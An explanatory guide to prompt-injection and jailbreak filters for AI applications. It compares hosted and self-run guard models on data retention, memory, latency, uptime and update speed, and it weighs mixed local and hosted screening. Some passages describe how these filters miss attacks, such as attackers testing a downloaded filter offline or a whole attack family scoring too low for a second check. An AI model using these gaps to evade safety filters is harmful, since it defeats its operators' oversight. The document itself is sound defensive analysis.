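With zero retention, the provider still reads every text but doesn't keep it, so an attacker or a court can't obtain old texts from the provider. These contracts can have exceptions. For chat models, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, even if the customer has zero retention. It can also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after giving written notice.

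An operator usually has to trust that the provider deletes the text, but can at least check the settings. Azure displays a "ContentLogging" value, which is false when Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. On Bedrock, a company can prevent its staff from choosing anything other than zero retention for main models. Bedrock then rejects requests to any model that requires retention.

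A contract with the provider doesn't cover logs that the operator turns on. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* explains that Model Armor's logs of its checks include the full prompts and answers. Google recommends starting in a mode that inspects text without blocking it, which is useful only with logging on. An operator who follows this advice and never deletes the logs may hold the largest collection of users' messages, even though the filter keeps none.

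Keeping no text also makes attacks harder to investigate. Sangfor's update system, for example, looks for new threats by grouping unusual conversations. Similarly, an operator whose filter failed open during an outage needs the unchecked texts to scan them later. As a compromise, an operator can keep texts in its own encrypted storage and delete them automatically after a few days, but an attack that goes unnoticed for longer than that would leave no text to study.

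## Running the filter on one's own machines

An operator that downloads a filter and runs it itself sends no text to a filter provider, and a provider's outage or unannounced model change can't affect its application. But the operator then has to do the provider's work, which means supplying the hardware, keeping the filter running, updating it when new attacks appear, and testing it in every language its users write in.

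Some downloadable filters are also available as hosted services. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, for example, documents a hosted version of Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 model. An operator who uses that version still sends text to an outside provider and depends on its service.

### Filters available for download

The table compares four families of downloadable filters. The details come from Meta's model card for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

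| Filter | Parameters | Released | Licence | Stated languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22 or 86 million | April 2025 | Llama 4 Community License | Evaluated in 8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | By October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 119, including dialects |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 21 or 117 billion | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None listed |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None listed |

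The Apache licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a model. Meta's licence has more conditions. An operator has to give Meta its legal name before downloading, and a product that contains the model must display "Built with Llama". Companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission.

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, but 13 of them make up 94% of its 1.19 million training examples. The developers translated material into only 15 additional languages, so for most of the 119 the filter probably relies on what its base model learned from ordinary text. Mistral says it is still working on Shieldstral's multilingual coverage.

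Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2 in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The larger model has a multilingual AUC of 0.995. The smaller one has a lower AUC, 0.942, because its base model has no multilingual version. Meta's developer page *Prompt Guard* recommends the smaller model mainly for English text on limited hardware.

A newer family of filters from Ant Group targets attacks on agents and comes in four sizes between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) reports F1 scores of at least 94% for all four on the team's own tests in 133 languages. The largest scored 91.3% on a test adapted from five public datasets. The team made that test by taking 562 English texts and having a model translate them, so it gives little information about attacks that speakers of other languages would write.

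### How much memory a filter needs

A filter's weights have to fit in memory before it can read anything:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes.

| Filter | Parameters | Weights at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, smallest | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 6 GB |
| Qwen3Guard, largest | 8 billion | 16 GB |
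| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 21 billion | 42 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 117 billion | 234 GB |

In addition to its weights, the filter needs memory for the numbers it computes while reading, and that amount grows with the length of the text and the number of texts it processes at once. Shieldstral runs on one 16 GB graphics processor with memory left over, but the weights of the largest Qwen3Guard alone would nearly fill the same processor's memory.

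Storing each parameter in fewer bytes reduces the memory a filter needs. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model has 21 billion parameters and fits in 16 GB, according to a model card quoted by the business-technology outlet TechInformed. That is at most 0.76 bytes per parameter. The model uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token, so it runs faster than its total size suggests, but all 21 billion must be in memory. OpenAI designed the larger model to fit on a single 80 GB processor.

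A filter can also be larger than its name suggests. The "86M" in the first Prompt Guard's name leaves out 192 million parameters that represent its vocabulary, according to Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*. At two bytes per parameter, the full model takes up 0.56 GB rather than 0.17 GB. Prompt Guard 2 has the same multilingual base model, so its larger version probably needs about as much. An ordinary server can hold a model of that size, and the first Prompt Guard can run without a graphics processor.

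Larger guard models are much slower without a GPU. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which guard models took on the order of seconds per check on an ordinary processor.

### Measured delay

Reflex-Guard's time of 37.6 milliseconds is the sum of two separate timings on a Tesla T4, an older graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. Computing the embedding takes 35.3 milliseconds, and LightGBM, the fastest of the seven classifiers, takes 2.3. Ahmed and colleagues also timed 100 complete requests, which include overheads such as converting data and waiting for the processor.

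| Classifier | Sum of the parts | Median request | Average request | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 37.6 ms | 41.7 ms | 54.9 ms | 284.7 ms |
| Logistic regression | 38.0 ms | 40.9 ms | 53.2 ms | 325.8 ms |
| HistGradientBoosting | 44.7 ms | 53.3 ms | 69.8 ms | 463.5 ms |

In their abstract, Ahmed and colleagues pair the 37.6 milliseconds with a detection rate of 95.9%, but that rate is for HistGradientBoosting, and LightGBM's was 95.8%. The slowest requests matter more to an operator. With a timeout of 0.3 seconds, some checks would fail even though the filter runs on the operator's own machines. The 99th percentile is uncertain, though, because in a sample of 100 requests it depends on one or two.

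Meta timed the two Prompt Guard 2 models at 19.3 and 92.4 milliseconds on an A100, a much faster processor. It recommends splitting texts longer than 512 tokens into sections and checking them in parallel. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports 45 to 57 milliseconds for its fast mode.

Comparable figures for hosted filters are hard to find. Ahmed and colleagues put the network delay for hosted filters at 100 to 300 milliseconds but don't report measuring it, and they took the timings of rival filters from other papers. GuardrailAgent's 6.8 seconds isn't a useful estimate, because a dedicated hosted filter should be much faster. An operator can compare candidates for its own application by timing a few thousand calls to each from its own servers, during both busy and quiet hours.

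### Capacity and uptime

At an average of 55 milliseconds per check, one copy of Reflex-Guard can handle about 18 checks a second if it runs them one at a time. The agent application that needed 13.5 checks a second would keep it busy 74% of the time. If traffic rose by more than about a third, requests would arrive faster than the filter could process them, and the queue would keep growing. The operator has to pay for enough capacity for the busiest hour, even if the machines are idle at night.

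Operators who run the filter themselves avoid the provider's outages, but their own machines can still fail. If the filter works 99.5% of the time, an application that fails closed is unavailable for the same 3.6 hours a month, whoever runs the filter. A second copy on another machine is simpler to arrange than a second hosted filter, because it uses the same thresholds and doesn't send inputs to another company. But a faulty update can disable both copies, so the operator should install a new version on one machine and monitor it before updating the other.

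### Whether a hosted provider updates faster

The main argument for a hosted filter is that its provider sees attacks on many customers and can update the filter for all of them at once. Suppose a new attack reaches each of 100 applications twice a day, and staff notice it only after collecting 30 similar texts, the minimum group size in Sangfor's update system. An operator working alone would need 15 days to collect them, while a provider serving all 100 applications would see 200 a day and need only 3.6 hours.

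This advantage depends on the provider studying its customers' text. OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Model Armor keep none by default. They could score each text for novelty before discarding it, but their staff would have no examples to read. An operator who chooses a hosted filter for its strict privacy terms may therefore lose much of the benefit of shared learning. Shared learning also helps less against an attack aimed at one company's application, because other customers never receive that attack.

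Evidence that providers update quickly comes mostly from the providers. The 16 hours that Ming and colleagues report for Sangfor is largely a vendor's own figure, and the researchers chose which six threats to describe in detail. OpenAI claims that its internal Safety Reasoner, on which it based gpt-oss-safeguard, lets it change policies faster than it could by retraining a classifier, but it gives no times.

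No one appears to have independently measured how quickly providers update their filters. Existing tests measure coverage at one moment, and they show that a large customer base doesn't guarantee good coverage. In Xin and colleagues' tests, for example, OpenAI's moderation service missed one published jailbreak almost entirely. A customer could measure update speed by sending the filter newly published attacks every day and recording when it first flags each one. The test should include harmless texts in the same style, because a provider can also stop an attack by blocking everything that looks like it.

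### How a self-run filter gets updated

The simplest way to update a self-run filter is to wait for its developer to release a new version. Meta released the first Prompt Guard in 2024 and the second in April 2025, and now tells developers to switch to the second. An operator that doesn't follow such announcements keeps running the old model. After switching, an operator has to choose a new threshold using its own traffic. NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small* (2026), the model card of another downloadable filter, recommends choosing the threshold this way after reporting false-alarm rates of 33.9%, 36.9% and 83.4% on three outside datasets.

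An operator can also change the filter, which few hosted services allow. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on examples from the operator's own application. *SingGuard-NSFA* describes a quicker method that leaves the main network unchanged and trains a small classifier on top of it for each new risk. The earlier classifiers work as before, and going from 5 classifiers to 50,000 added only 9 milliseconds. The operator still needs labelled examples of the attack.

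An operator whose filter reads a written policy can respond before collecting enough examples for training. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports two tests in which a filter was given rules at the time of the check. The rules banned new kinds of goods from an online shop in the first test and widened or narrowed an existing category in the second.

| Filter | New rules: detected | New rules: precision | Changed rules: detected | Changed rules: precision |
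|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |

New rules caused few false alarms but missed between a sixth and a third of the violations. When rules were changed, a third to a half of the alarms were false. YuFeng-XGuard's developers made both tests, which favours their model. Their 0.6-billion-parameter version can't take new rules. OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a written rule may work best as a stopgap until a retrained filter is ready.

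If a filter can be downloaded, an attacker can also run it themselves and test as many wordings as they like without anyone noticing. Attempts against a hosted filter pass through the provider's service, which can detect repeated failures and limit the account. A prompt that gets past the public version of a filter may well get past an operator's fine-tuned copy too.

### Sending only uncertain inputs to a hosted filter

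An operator can combine local and hosted filters by setting two thresholds on the local filter, as Kramár and colleagues did with their probe, and sending only the prompts that score between them to the hosted filter. If 5% of prompts fall in that range, 5,000 of every 100,000 leave the operator's machines.

An outage then affects far fewer users. Suppose the 100,000 prompts arrive evenly over a month and the hosted filter is down for 3.6 hours. About 500 prompts would arrive during the outage. All of them would need the hosted filter if it checked every prompt, but under the mixed arrangement only about 25 would, and blocking those is a minor inconvenience. The average delay falls too. If the local check takes 55 milliseconds and the hosted one adds 140, the average is 62 milliseconds, although one prompt in twenty takes 195.

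The privacy gain is probably smaller than 95%, because the uncertain prompts aren't a random sample. Questions about drugs, self-harm or computer security are more likely than questions about recipes to get middling scores and to be sensitive. The operator still needs the same contract with the provider for 5,000 prompts as for 100,000.

The larger problem is that the hosted filter never sees an attack that the local filter confidently passes. If the local filter blocks a share b of attacks and sends on a share u, and the hosted filter catches a share h of those it receives, then

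detection rate = b + u × h

The next table uses invented figures, with h at 90%.

| | Blocked locally | Sent on | Passed locally | Detected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks | 80% | 12% | 8% | 90.8% |
| New attacks | 10% | 10% | 80% | 19% |

Even a perfect hosted filter would raise detection of the new attacks only to 20%. The operator would pay a provider that may have learned about them from other customers, but would send it only a tenth of the relevant prompts.

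Ahmed and colleagues suggest sending prompts that score near Reflex-Guard's threshold of 0.25 to a person or a slower language model. But in the attack family that the filter missed completely, the 60 prompts averaged 0.05, and none reached 0.07. An application that sent prompts scoring between 0.15 and 0.35 for this second check would have sent none of them. Prompt Guard 2 had the same problem in Biswas's tests.

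Lowering the bottom of the range to 0.03 would have included all 60. It is unclear how many harmless prompts the application would also have sent, because Ahmed and colleagues' figures contradict each other. They report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, but the precision and detection rate they give for the same classifier imply that it blocked about 6% of those prompts at a threshold of 0.25.

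A random sample can reveal some of the attacks that the local filter passes with high confidence. If the operator also sends out 1% of the prompts that the filter passes, about 950 more prompts leave the operator's machines each month, and an attack that gets past the filter 1,000 times will appear in the sample about ten times. The operator then has a chance to notice the attack and update the local filter, although sampling doesn't stop the attack itself.

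Another option is to choose prompts for a second check by topic instead of by score. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out texts about subjects such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then reviews them. A well-disguised request still gets the second check if the small classifier recognises its subject. But so do many harmless texts on sensitive subjects, which makes this approach a poor fit for a hosted filter.

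The second check can also run locally. An operator could screen every prompt with a small filter and send those that are uncertain or on sensitive subjects to gpt-oss-safeguard, running on its own processor with 16 GB of memory. No text would leave the operator's machines for filtering, and the slow model would process only part of the traffic. The operator would still have to find new attacks without help from a provider that sees other customers' traffic.
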